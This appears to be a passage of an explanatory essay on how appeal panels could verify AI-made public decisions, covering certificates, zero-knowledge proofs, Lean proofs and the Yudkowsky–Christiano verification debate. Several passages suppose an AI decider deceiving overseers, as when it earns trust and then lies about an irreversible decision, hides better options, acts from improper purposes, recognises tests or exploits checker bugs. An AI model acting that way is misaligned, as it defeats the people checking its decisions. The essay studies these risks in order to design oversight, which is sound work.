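4. Councillor 5 alone would choose Abbey. Abbey is the only winner that she and the other four have in common, so Abbey wins.

Any councillor can follow this in a minute. But a councillor who thinks only first choices should count would see a tie between Abbey and Castle, with two each. She would have to reject the axiom about opposite rankings, since councillors 1 and 2 put only Abbey and Castle first. The derivation gives her no reason to accept that axiom, but it shows her which step she disagrees with.

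Peters and colleagues showed in *Explainable Voting* (2020) that such chains need not be very long. For the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its position on each ballot, the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of options, no matter how many people vote.

Supporters of a losing option may want to know why it lost, and the explanation need not include the full derivation. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, look for the smallest set of head-to-head results that proves an option must lose, whatever happened in the other contests. Suppose five possible sites for a clinic are compared in pairs, and the site that wins the most contests is chosen. If a site has lost three of its four contests, it has won at most one. The other four sites share at least nine of the ten wins, so one of them must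 have won at least three. Three results are therefore enough to prove the defeat. With 20 options there are 190 contests, but under this rule at most 20 results are needed to prove that an option lost.

In *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) study votes that choose several winners at once, such as the projects a town will fund. They give each voter an imaginary budget to spend on funded projects the voter approves of. Each project costs one unit, and the supporters of any unfunded project must not have more than one unit left in total.

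Suppose a town funds three equally expensive projects. Its 200 northern residents approve only of northern projects, and its 100 southern residents approve only of southern ones. If the town funds two northern projects and one southern one, every resident can have a budget of 1/100 of a project's cost and spend all of it, leaving no money for a project that lost. If the town funds three northern projects, northern residents need an average budget of at least 3/200. Southern residents spend nothing, and their average budget can be at most 1/100, because with more they could have bought a project of their own. Their smaller budgets mean they had less influence, and anyone can check this by adding up the payments.

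One outcome can have many valid sets of budgets, so an authority could choose the most flattering set. The method also assumes that influence should be proportional, which a supporter of simple majority rule would dispute.

### Taxes and benefits

Tax and benefit law often sets out rules in enough detail for a program to apply them. In Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in 2021, programmers put each piece of code directly below the passage of law it carries out, so that a lawyer can compare the two. The language also follows the way statutes are usually written, with a general rule first and exceptions later. When its creators translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found an error in the government's software.

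Consider a made-up statute:

- Section 1: a household with a child receives £200 a month.
- Section 2: if its income is above £3,000 a month, it receives £100 instead.
- Section 3: section 2 does not apply if the child is disabled.

A family with an income of £3,200 and a disabled child receives £100 and appeals. The office's derivation cites section 1, then section 2 because 3,200 is more than 3,000. It omits section 3, which cancels section 2, so the family is owed £200. A panel can see the error by reading three lines of law.

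Real statutes have thousands of provisions, so the panel might worry about an exception that neither side mentioned. Running the whole program on the family's facts checks for this, provided the program covers the whole statute. If two exceptions conflict and the law does not say which prevails, a Catala program reports an error instead of choosing one, and a person then has to resolve the conflict.

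A mistake in translating the law would affect every case the same way, and running the program again would not reveal it. Someone has to compare the code with the statute, though only once for each version of the law. The program also needs some answers as inputs. It can apply section 3 once somebody has entered that the child is disabled, but it cannot decide whether a borderline condition counts as a disability. An AI system might fill in that answer, and the derivation would look just as sound if the answer were wrong.

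### Confidential files

Claimants often want to know that an office applied the same rule to everyone, but they cannot inspect other people's files. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using two cryptographic tools to prove this *procedural regularity* without revealing the files. A *commitment* works like the cryptographic fingerprint that stopped the decider from changing its list during spot checks, and also hides its contents. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden information is true while revealing nothing else about that information.

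Suppose an office pays one claimant £300 and another £500, and wants to prove that the total is £800 without publishing the individual amounts. It counts in hundreds of pounds and works modulo 23.

1. For each amount *a*, the office picks a secret random number *r* and publishes 2ᵃ × 3ʳ. For the first claimant it picks *r* = 4, and 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 leaves a remainder of 4. For the second it picks *r* = 2, and 2⁵ × 3² = 288 leaves 12.
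2. It then announces the total, 8, and the sum of its random numbers, 6.
3. An auditor multiplies the published numbers and gets 4 × 12 = 48, which leaves 2. The auditor also computes 2⁸ × 3⁶ = 186,624, which leaves 2 as well, so the total is consistent with the commitments.

The published 4 does not reveal the first payment, because every amount from 0 to 10 would give 4 with a suitable random number. In this toy version the office could cheat, because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, which it could use to claim a different amount when it opens a commitment. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find such a relation by known methods. As with the earlier protocols that rely on cryptography, we don't know how long this protection would last against a superhuman system.

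Zero-knowledge proofs extend the idea from sums to any rule that a computer can apply. The office would publish a commitment to each file and, if the rule must stay secret, a commitment to the rule. With each decision, it would supply a proof that applying the rule to the file gives that result. The claimant could open her own file to check the facts, and her software could check the proof and confirm that the office applied the same committed rule to her as to everyone else. The Houston teachers could have used such a proof to check their scores without seeing the company's code, although it would not have shown whether the scores measured good teaching.

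An official could still help a friend by paying him outside the system, where there would be no proof to check. Someone therefore has to compare the list of committed decisions with the payments the office made.

Governments already use zero-knowledge proofs for some narrower tasks. Some Swiss cantons have used a Swiss Post system for online voting since 2023. It shuffles encrypted votes so nobody can link a vote to a voter, and proves that the shuffle did not change, remove or add any votes. Google announced in 2025 that it was adding such proofs to its Wallet app so users can prove they are over 18 without showing a date of birth. Proving that a large AI model produced a particular decision takes much more computation than running the model. Like a rerun, such a proof would not show that the decision was correct.

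### Claims about whole populations

Many policies rest on statistics. When the important cases are common, such as claimants who wait more than two months, a panel can estimate their share from a few hundred random files. A prover is more useful when the important cases are rare. Suppose 100 payments out of a million are wrong by £100,000 each. A random sample of 1,000 payments has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. If the decider lists all 100, the panel can check them and establish that the office has lost at least £10 million. The list does not establish that the office lost no more than that, which is again harder to prove.

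Questioning the decider can save even more work. Suppose the decider wants to move staff because two regional offices now receive different mixes of cases, and there are a million possible combinations of age, illness, income and so on. The more combinations there are, the more files the panel would need to find such a difference by sampling alone. The panel can instead give the decider the olive oil test, replacing the cups with random files from the two offices and removing anything that names the office.

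If the mixes differ enough for the decider to name the right office 60% of the time, 300 files are enough. The panel accepts the claim if the decider gets at least 165 right, and the chance of a wrong verdict is below 5% whether the mixes differ this much or are the same. The number of files needed does not depend on the number of combinations. The method cannot test a claim that the two mixes are the same, because the decider could support it by deliberately guessing badly.

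*Verifying the Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) gives interactive proofs for a wide range of statistics that depend only on how often values occur, such as the number of distinct values. With *N* possible values, the number of samples the verifier needs grows roughly with the square root of *N*. Without a prover, finding some of these statistics takes nearly *N* samples.

All these methods require the panel to draw its sample from the original records, and even an honestly drawn sample would give a faulty statistic if the register were faulty.

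### The types compared

The table also includes planning decisions, where a few multipliers can prove that no permitted plan does better.

| Decision | Certificate | Who checks it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School place | Published cutoffs | Each pupil, plus an auditor with the full list | False cutoffs or false claims of eligibility |
| Election result | Random sample of paper ballots | Election officials, with observers | Lost or replaced ballots |
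| Choice by vote under agreed principles | Chain of steps from the axioms | Any voter who can see the ballots | Disagreement about the axioms |
| Tax bill or benefit | Derivation that cites each section of law | The claimant or the appeal panel | Errors in translating the law, and judgments entered as facts |
| Decision on a confidential file | Commitments and a zero-knowledge proof | The claimant's software or an auditor | False entries, and payments outside the system |
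| Claim about a population | Random sample, or answers to unpredictable questions | A statistician with access to the original records | Errors in the records |
| Best plan within fixed limits | Multipliers, one for each limit | The panel, with a computer for large plans | Wrong limits or the wrong goal |

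## Which decisions cannot, and why?

School places, vote counts and tax bills suit certificates because people have fixed the rule in advance and can inspect the facts it uses. Many important decisions lack one or both of these features. Five obstacles account for most of the difficulty:

- The merit of the decision lies in its future effects, as with interest rates and epidemic measures.
- The decider claims that nothing better existed, but nobody can list the options, as when a government says that no milder restriction would have worked.
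- The standard is open or disputed, as when a family court decides what is best for a child.
- The verdict hangs on a close balance of judgments, as when a research funder picks the last project it can afford.
- The panel cannot see the evidence or collect it again, as in a deportation based on secret intelligence.

### Effects that nobody has seen yet

Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate by half a point because an AI system predicts that this will bring inflation down from 4% to 2% within two years. A parliamentary committee can confirm today's inflation figure and rerun the calculation, but it cannot confirm the prediction. Waiting two years only partly helps, because nobody can observe what inflation would have been without the rate increase. If inflation turns out to be 3%, the prediction may have been wrong, or a jump in oil prices may have added a point.

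Epidemic measures have the same problem. During the Covid-19 pandemic, businesses and churches challenged closure orders in court while the virus was still spreading, so judges had to rule before the effects were known. Even afterwards, a fall in infections during a closure may have come partly from people choosing to stay at home.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives a simpler example. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. A diet is still easier to check than an interest rate, because researchers can assign it to some people and not to others, whereas a country has only one central bank rate at a time.

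### Can people check a plan they could not have made?

AI safety researchers have argued about this for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an argument against it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He had in mind a plan powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, but his premises could also apply to an ambitious public policy:

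1. The system considers options that people would not think of, so they cannot go through all the possibilities themselves.
2. A plan takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. Inspecting the plan therefore does not tell them whether its consequences will be good.
3. If people could not have made the plan, it uses something they did not know. At the very least, they did not know that these actions would lead to the result they wanted.
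4. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.

Yudkowsky concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of a system's plans in a field, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. He compares the problem to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

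The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weakest. In the benefits case, the panel did not know about the payroll entry either, but it could confirm the entry once the decider pointed to it. The argument works only when people cannot confirm the missing fact even after someone tells them. People often cannot confirm a claim such as "These measures will prevent 500 deaths", even after hearing it.

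People in the thirteenth century could also have switched the machine on and felt the cold air. That would have been a good test of whether it cools a room, but it would not have shown them that a common coolant could damage the ozone layer. Chemists realised this only in 1974, after the coolant had been in use for about four decades.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and engineering. In discussion, he has given several examples. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could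 have invented it. It is also much easier to tell whether a computer chip is good than to build a good one.

Several of these examples depend on testing. Christiano thinks the point about chips is clearest when people can run experiments on the chip, and for software he assumes that the checker can use the program and has explanations and good tests from its author. His reply is therefore strong for the parts of a policy that officials can test, such as new software for dispatching ambulances. It is much weaker for an interest rate, because officials cannot realistically test a rate before they set it.

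John Wentworth, who gave the halting program as a case where checking is harder than finding, thinks that poor checking is common even in ordinary shopping. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or fridge, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had not noticed, and that the fault would have been worth the cost of fixing. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows indoor air outside and so draws warm air back in. He also criticises the official energy ratings, so a buyer who checked the label could still miss the fault.

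Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that "verification is easier than generation" is a different claim from "verification is easy". He wrote that he doesn't much care if he missed faults in his fridge, unless building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter made the same point by noting that most people can tell whether a water bottle leaks, but very few know how to make one.

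Shah's comparison is the right one for somebody choosing between delegating a job and doing it, but an appeal panel also has to finish the check in the time it has. If designing a hospital network takes 10,000 hours and checking the design takes 2,000, checking takes only a fifth as long. But a panel with 40 hours could do only a partial check, which might miss most of the serious errors.

Wentworth's argument has limits too. A fridge with a hidden fault is usually much better than no fridge, and a panel that overturned every policy with a hidden fault would leave few in place. His evidence is also only his impression of his own belongings. When one commenter learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever features instead of faults. Wentworth agrees that the claim is testable but says that testing it would take a lot of work, since someone would have to research many products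 in depth.

He later said that if people's survival depends on a property of an AI system that they cannot check, being able to check all its other properties does not make it safe to delegate the work. Similarly, an epidemic plan could be right about hospital beds, costs and legal powers but still be a disaster because it was wrong about how people would behave.

More recent writers consider what people can do when they cannot judge the work directly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah compares delegating research to AI with hiring people more competent than he is. One risk is that a new colleague's work looks good only because Shah is bad at evaluating it, and he thinks such risks are more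 severe with AI.

A public body in this position can look at how well the system's earlier plans turned out. That is better than judging how convincing the new plan sounds, but unlike a certificate, a track record is useful only if the system behaves in the new case as it did in the old ones.

### Options nobody can list

When a government restricts a basic right, courts in Europe and many other places ask whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim. Suppose a city closes its street markets for a month to slow an outbreak, and the traders appeal. The city has to defend the claim that none of the milder measures it could have taken would have slowed the outbreak as much.

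Such a "no" is hard to prove even for the route of a mobile clinic, but software can at least work through the possibilities, because a route has a clear definition. Nobody can define the full set of epidemic measures, so even a computer of unlimited speed would have nothing definite to search.

In practice, the traders can narrow the question by proposing an alternative, such as admitting only 50 customers at a time. The city then has to explain why that would not have worked. A second AI system could propose hundreds of alternatives and pick the most promising, which would make the appeal a much better test. But if the panel rejects them all, it has learned only that this system did not find a better measure. The decider might even know of one and not mention it. The panel also still has to rely on forecasts of the measures' effects to compare them.

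### Standards that are open or disputed

The Children Act 1989, which covers England and Wales, makes a child's welfare the court's paramount consideration when it decides how the child should be brought up. The Act lists seven matters for courts to consider, including the child's wishes, the likely effect of a change and any risk of harm, but does not specify how much weight each should have.

Suppose a nine-year-old boy's parents have separated, and his mother wants to take him with her when she moves 300 miles away for a new job. The parents may agree that she has done most of the childcare and that he wants to stay near his friends. If they disagreed, a certificate could establish these facts. But two careful judges could accept every fact and still reach different decisions.

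Wentworth's fridge example shows why a cleverer proof would not help. He cannot write a test that a fridge would pass only if it were the best one for him by his own long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a fridge was the best one, he could not check the proof, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. One commenter on his post points out that more computing power would not solve this. People can describe methods that would solve many hard mathematical problems given enough time, but they cannot describe any method for identifying the best fridge. A family court could not check a proof that the boy should move, for the same reason.

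Some open standards are merely vague. If a landlord has to give "reasonable" notice of a visit, nearly everyone would accept a week and reject ten minutes. The panel can settle a case in between with a poll, as in the debate about caffeine research. Polling is less useful when people disagree about the aim itself, such as whether a child's present happiness should count for more than his future prospects. A poll would show which opinion was more popular, but not whether it was right.

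Legislators could replace an open standard with a points system, and a panel could then check each decision in minutes. But the judges' disagreement about the boy would become a disagreement about how many points his friends are worth. Legislators would have to settle that in advance for every family, including those in circumstances they had not imagined.

### Close calls

Suppose a research funder can afford 20 projects, and the average scores of the projects ranked 20th and 21st differ by a tenth of a point. Individual reviewers' scores vary around each project's average with a standard deviation of one point. If five new reviewers scored each project, they would reverse the order about 44% of the time. The funder would need about 540 reviewers for each project to have a 95% chance of ranking the two correctly.

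If the project in 21st place appeals, any certificate showing that its rejection was right must include at least that many judgments. Debate does not solve the problem either, because a correct verdict with such a small margin looks the same as a wrong one caused by a few mistakes.

The funder can make a weaker claim instead. It may be able to prove that 15 projects were clearly better than these two, that 60 were clearly worse, and that the rest were too close to separate. It can then draw lots among the close ones in public, so that anyone can check the draw. The British Academy does something similar with some of its research grants. This is acceptable when the public loses little whichever project is chosen, but few people would want a court to decide by lot where a child should live.

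### Evidence the panel cannot see or collect again

In Britain, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission hears appeals against some deportations on national security grounds. The government may keep part of its evidence secret from the person it wants to deport. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, can see this evidence and challenge it, but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. This seriously handicaps the advocate, because the person may be the only one who knows, for example, that he was somewhere else on the day the evidence describes.

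A zero-knowledge proof could show that the decider applied an approved rule to the secret file, but not that the informant quoted in the file told the truth.

Other evidence is public but disappears. A food inspector closes a restaurant because of mouse droppings, and by the time of the appeal the owner has cleaned the kitchen. A panel could still check the inspector's report against photographs and sealed samples if someone took them at the time and the decider could not alter them. Governments can therefore greatly reduce this obstacle by planning ahead. Planning helps much less when an asylum seeker says that guards beat him in a foreign prison and kept no record of it.

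### Closing a hospital

Large decisions often combine several of these obstacles. Suppose a health authority wants to close the hospital in a district of 200,000 people and send its patients to a larger one in a nearby city. An AI system recommends the closure. It predicts that more specialised care will prevent 40 deaths a year among the district's residents and that longer journeys will cause 15, a net reduction of 25. It also predicts savings of £12 million a year, most of which would go to a poorer district. The residents appeal, and the panel splits the recommendation into separate claims.

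| Claim | What the panel can check now | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Travel times | Ambulance logs, and timed journeys from randomly chosen addresses | Traffic and demand for ambulances after the closure |
| Costs | Audited accounts and signed contracts | Savings that depend on future staffing and demand |
| Legal duties | Whether the authority published its plans, consulted residents and assessed the effect on disabled people | Whether it considered the responses with an open mind |
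| Deaths | Past records, and whether the forecast follows from its stated inputs | Whether 25 fewer people will die each year |
| Fairness between districts | Spending per person and journey times in each district | How much one district may lose so that another can gain |
| No better plan | Each alternative that somebody has proposed, using the same inputs | Alternatives that nobody has proposed |

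The panel can check most of what matters about current travel times and costs, and about legal duties, but the case for the closure rests mainly on deaths, fairness and the lack of a better plan.

The checks are still worthwhile because they can catch wrong inputs, which make a forecast unreliable. Suppose the decider assumed that ambulances average 60 km an hour, but according to the logs they average 45. A 20 km journey then takes 27 minutes instead of 20, and the estimate of 15 extra deaths is probably too low. The panel can send the plan back for this reason without judging how hospitals should be organised. But the forecast may still be wrong even if every input is correct.

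Closing the hospital would not settle the matter soon either. A district of this size has about 2,000 deaths a year, and chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about 45. The panel would need about 25 years of figures from before the closure and another 25 years from after it to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing a fall of 25 deaths a year from ordinary variation. Nothing else that affects deaths could change during that time.

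If deaths rose instead, the panel might never find out why. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, a worker who built one component cannot tell whether that component was to blame. Similarly, a rise in deaths after a hospital closes could be due to errors in the forecast, problems with the ambulance service or the city hospital's staffing, or a bad winter for flu.

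### Proving that limits were respected

The decider could prove only that closing the hospital meets limits that elected councillors set in advance, and drop the claim that it is the best plan. For example, the councillors might require that every address be within 45 minutes of an emergency department and that spending per person fall by at most 3% in any district. The panel could check both against current journey times and the approved budget.

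This remedy protects people against the harms the limits describe. But if 1,000 plans meet the limits, the panel has to approve the worst as readily as the best. The councillors also have to think of each harm beforehand. Wentworth argues that the properties people can easily check seldom include all the ones they care about. His example is a desk and chair that seem fine until his neck starts to hurt, and even then he has to work out why. A hospital plan could likewise meet every limit on distance and cost while making it much harder for elderly patients to receive visitors.

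If councillors tried to cover unforeseen harms by capping the outcome itself, for instance at ten extra deaths a year, the panel would again have to check a forecast of deaths.

Limits on actions are easier to enforce. A central bank that may change its rate by at most half a point at each meeting can do only limited damage before somebody reconsiders. Such limits work less well when a single permitted step is irreversible. Demolishing the old hospital and selling the land, for example, might stay within every limit on travel and spending. Councillors could forbid irreversible steps altogether, but delay can also do irreversible harm, as when people die in an epidemic while a government waits for more evidence.

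### Trials that can be undone

The authority could instead send emergency patients to the city for three years and keep the old hospital ready to reopen. This trial would replace part of the forecast with observations. Wei notes that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as preparing the answer key for a mathematics problem. Here, before anyone sees the data, people would choose what to measure, a similar district for comparison and the result that would end the closure.

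If the decider chose the measure afterwards, it could pick whichever looked best. If 20 unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

A well-chosen measure also shortens the trial. Suppose 200 of the district's 2,000 yearly deaths come from heart attacks, strokes and severe injuries, and the predicted fall of 25 deaths is entirely within this group. Comparing these deaths for two and a half years before and after the closure would then be as informative as comparing all deaths for 25 years before and after. That gives only a 50% chance of detecting the fall. For a 95% chance, the panel would need about eight years on each side, and by then reopening the hospital might no longer be realistic.

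Trials also miss rare events. If floods cut the road to the city in one year out of 20, a three-year trial has only a 14% chance of including such a year. Some harms also take a long time to appear. A commenter on Wentworth's post lists technologies, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, that people recognised as failures only after building and selling them, in some cases decades later.

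A trial may also be harder to undo than it looks. During a "temporary" closure, the surgeons may find other jobs, and a patient may die because of the longer journey. Cutting an interest rate again does not revive the firms that went bankrupt while it was high. Other decisions allow no trial. English courts, for example, almost never undo an adoption.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns the extreme case, in which failure kills everyone and nobody gets a second attempt. Christiano agrees that people would have to get the first attempt right, but he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and smaller failures beforehand. An authority making a less extreme decision, such as whether to close a hospital, can also learn something from other districts that have closed theirs, although it will have to judge how similar those districts are to its own.

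### Scored forecasts

A public body can also evaluate the process instead of the plan by scoring the decider's predictions. The decider gives a probability for each prediction and states in advance how and when the outcome will be judged. An independent office then calculates the decider's Brier score. For frequent events, a record builds up quickly. With about 290 yes-or-no predictions, the office can tell a system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, with about a 5% chance of error in either direction.

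The office could collect that many predictions within a few years by scoring forecasts of next week's admissions separately for several hospital departments. But an authority may close only one hospital in a decade, and a system that predicts admissions well may be poor at predicting the effects of a closure. The office also cannot score predictions about options that nobody chose. If the hospital closes, the office can compare deaths with the forecast, but it will never learn how many people would have died had the hospital stayed open.

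For minor decisions, the authority could avoid this problem by sometimes choosing at random. For example, it could randomly pick which clinics send patients reminder messages, then compare them with the clinics that don't. But few residents would accept a lottery to decide which hospitals close.

A good average is also weak protection against a dishonest decider. It could make a thousand accurate predictions to earn trust and then lie about an irreversible decision. Even an honest decider's estimates of rare disasters are very hard to score. Suppose it puts the risk of disaster from each of 20 irreversible decisions at 1%, but the true risk is 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them leads to disaster, and the record would then look perfect. By the earlier formula for spot checks, ruling out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence would take 299 decisions without a disaster, and the authority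 would have to take the risk each time.

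## What can a valid certificate leave unproved?

A decision can be wrong even when the decider supplies a certificate and the panel checks it correctly. A certificate proves one exact statement, its *specification*, from supplied facts. The statement may differ from what people wanted to know, and the facts may be false. The rules may also permit many options, which lets the decider pick one out of malice. A person who loses her income may also want reasons that the proof doesn't contain.

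### The statement that was proved

The gap between a specification and its purpose is easiest to see in mathematics, where checking is close to perfect. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, one of the most widely used, people or AI systems write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small component called the *kernel* checks every step. The rest of the software can be large and contain bugs, because a false proof should pass only if the kernel accepts it.

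Kernels sometimes fail. On 25 July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, according to a developers' account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug, which the developers fixed an hour after receiving a report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any theorem, even under the strictest recommended check. A separately written checker did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit a different bug in each. A tribunal should therefore use several independent checkers, though even that might not stop a decider that is better than people at finding bugs.

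Even a perfect kernel can establish only that a theorem has a valid proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats what the theorem means as a separate question. In its strictest procedure, someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The tool cannot detect a mistake in the trusted file. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to prove a complicated statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that is not the Riemann hypothesis. A dishonest author could also change a definition that no referee is likely to open, or swap a character for one that looks the same, as ammkrn points out in *Adversarial inputs*.

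OpenAI has since produced more proofs than mathematicians can easily read. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, after giving the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it. All three manuscripts came from a group of results without Lean proofs, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), which fits the view that Lean is good at catching such errors.

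A valid Lean proof does not show that the written paper accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code and the written paper for an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that they contain different arguments. In one place, OpenAI's paper claims a bound that relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two proofs.

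In a smaller example from the same paper, Bastounis and his co-authors asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty argument into Lean. The argument was meant to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but it factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factors in its translation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

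Even a correct headline can mislead. OpenAI's result concerns fluids pushed by an outside force, which is enough under the terms of the prize for this problem. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that it is still unknown whether the equations can break down without such a force. Readers who care about that question would have to read the statement closely to learn that the result doesn't answer it.

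This can happen more easily with public rules than in mathematics. Suppose councillors require every home to be within 45 minutes of an emergency department. Several formal statements look like that rule.

| Statement proved | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| The average journey takes at most 45 minutes | Some villages are 90 minutes away |
| Every address in the register is within 45 minutes by road at midday | Journeys take 70 minutes in the rush hour |
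| Every address in the register has a department within 45 minutes | The nearest department closes at night |

The last two statements are also true if the register fails to load and the list of addresses is empty, because no address on the list breaks the rule. Lean would accept a very short proof of either one.

A tribunal can test a specification before relying on it. It could check plans with known faults against the specification, such as one that leaves a village 90 minutes away, and confirm that each one fails. Two teams could also write the specification separately and have a program search for a plan that passes one version and fails the other. The people doing this work should be independent of the decider, as in Lean's strictest procedure.

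Such tests find only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. Ten AI agents recently wrote a file-compression program and proved it correct in Lean. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested the program and found two bugs, one of which let an attacker make it unusable. The proofs were still valid because nobody had specified that the program must prevent this.

### False inputs

A valid proof can also leave the difficult part as an assumption, as *The Positive Defect Problem* openly does. Lean has checked every step in its library, but the library does not formalize fluids or the Navier–Stokes equation. The equation enters only through assumptions that the reader has to accept. A government decision likewise depends on assumed facts about people.

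Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government recalculated past welfare payments. When it lacked a person's fortnightly earnings, it often divided their annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the calculation shows that the government overpaid her.

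A certificate for that calculation would pass any check of the arithmetic, and her annual total would match the tax records. The false input is the claim that she earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people in this way.

The earlier estimates of how much certificates help hold only if none of the 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 appeals passes the check, and false inputs can let some through. If 20 of the 50 rest on false records and come with valid certificates, those 20 stand. The panel redecides the 315 cases that have no certificate and gets 10% of them wrong, or about 32. The total is about 52 errors, slightly more than the 50 there would be without appeals.

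The more records a certificate relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If 1% of the entries in a register are wrong, a certificate that relies on ten independent entries has about a 10% chance of including a false one. Comparing two registers helps only if their information comes from separate sources. In Britain, the benefits department gets earnings data from the tax authority, which gets it from employers' payroll reports. A payroll mistake can therefore appear in all three places, so their agreement doesn't show that the figure is correct.

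People also sometimes falsify records they know others will inspect. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues fabricating records or changing their content or timing. Brandes also draws on work showing that a log written only by the organisation under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing. A claimant therefore needs the right to challenge an input even when the certificate is valid, and the tribunal needs the power to get evidence from outside the office, such as the claimant's payslips.

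### Choosing among permitted options

Suppose a city has to repair its water pipes, and 1,000 timetables for the work meet every limit on cost, noise and traffic. One of them closes the street outside a bookshop throughout December, and the bookseller has been campaigning against the mayor. The decider picks that timetable and gives a valid proof that it meets every limit.

Courts have ruled on human versions of this. In 1990 an English court quashed Derbyshire County Council's decision to stop advertising teaching jobs in newspapers whose owner also published the *Sunday Times*, which had criticised the council's leader. The council could choose where to advertise, but it could not use that choice as punishment. In *Porter v Magill* (2001), leaders of Westminster council had planned to sell more council homes in marginal wards, where they expected the buyers to vote Conservative. The House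 of Lords held that the council had the power to sell homes, but that using it for electoral advantage was an *improper purpose*.

The American doctrine of *pretext* concerns false reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the Commerce Secretary could lawfully add a citizenship question to the census, and that the evidence could support doing so. But it refused to let the decision stand because his stated reason, helping to enforce voting rights law, seemed contrived. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards.

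These doctrines matter here because they apply to decisions that are within the rules. But the courts relied on evidence such as meetings, emails and the order of events. An AI system may leave no comparable evidence, or its stated reasoning may not reflect its actual reasons. A panel could still restore the system's earlier state, replace the bookseller with a shopkeeper who supports the mayor, and run the decision again. If the timetable changes, the panel has strong evidence of an improper purpose. If it doesn't, the system may have been fair, or it may have recognised the test.

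Statistics can help when the abuse is common. Suppose 5% of a city's 10,000 businesses have criticised it publicly, and the decider selects 100 businesses for inspection. A fair draw would include about five critics, and the chance of it including 15 or more is less than one in 7,000. But if the decider punishes only one critic a year, the figures will look normal.

A better protection is to fix the method of choosing beforehand. The city could require the cheapest permitted timetable, although it may be hard to prove that no cheaper one exists. It could also draw lots. A lottery needs several safeguards:

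- The rule has to define which timetables enter the draw. If the decider writes the list, it can include 900 slight variations on the timetable that closes the bookseller's street.
- The draw has to be public and happen once, after the list is final. If 1% of the timetables hurt the bookseller and the decider can secretly repeat the draw 100 times, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one of them.
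- The list should contain only good timetables, for instance those that cost at most 1% more than the cheapest. Otherwise the city will usually end up with a mediocre one.

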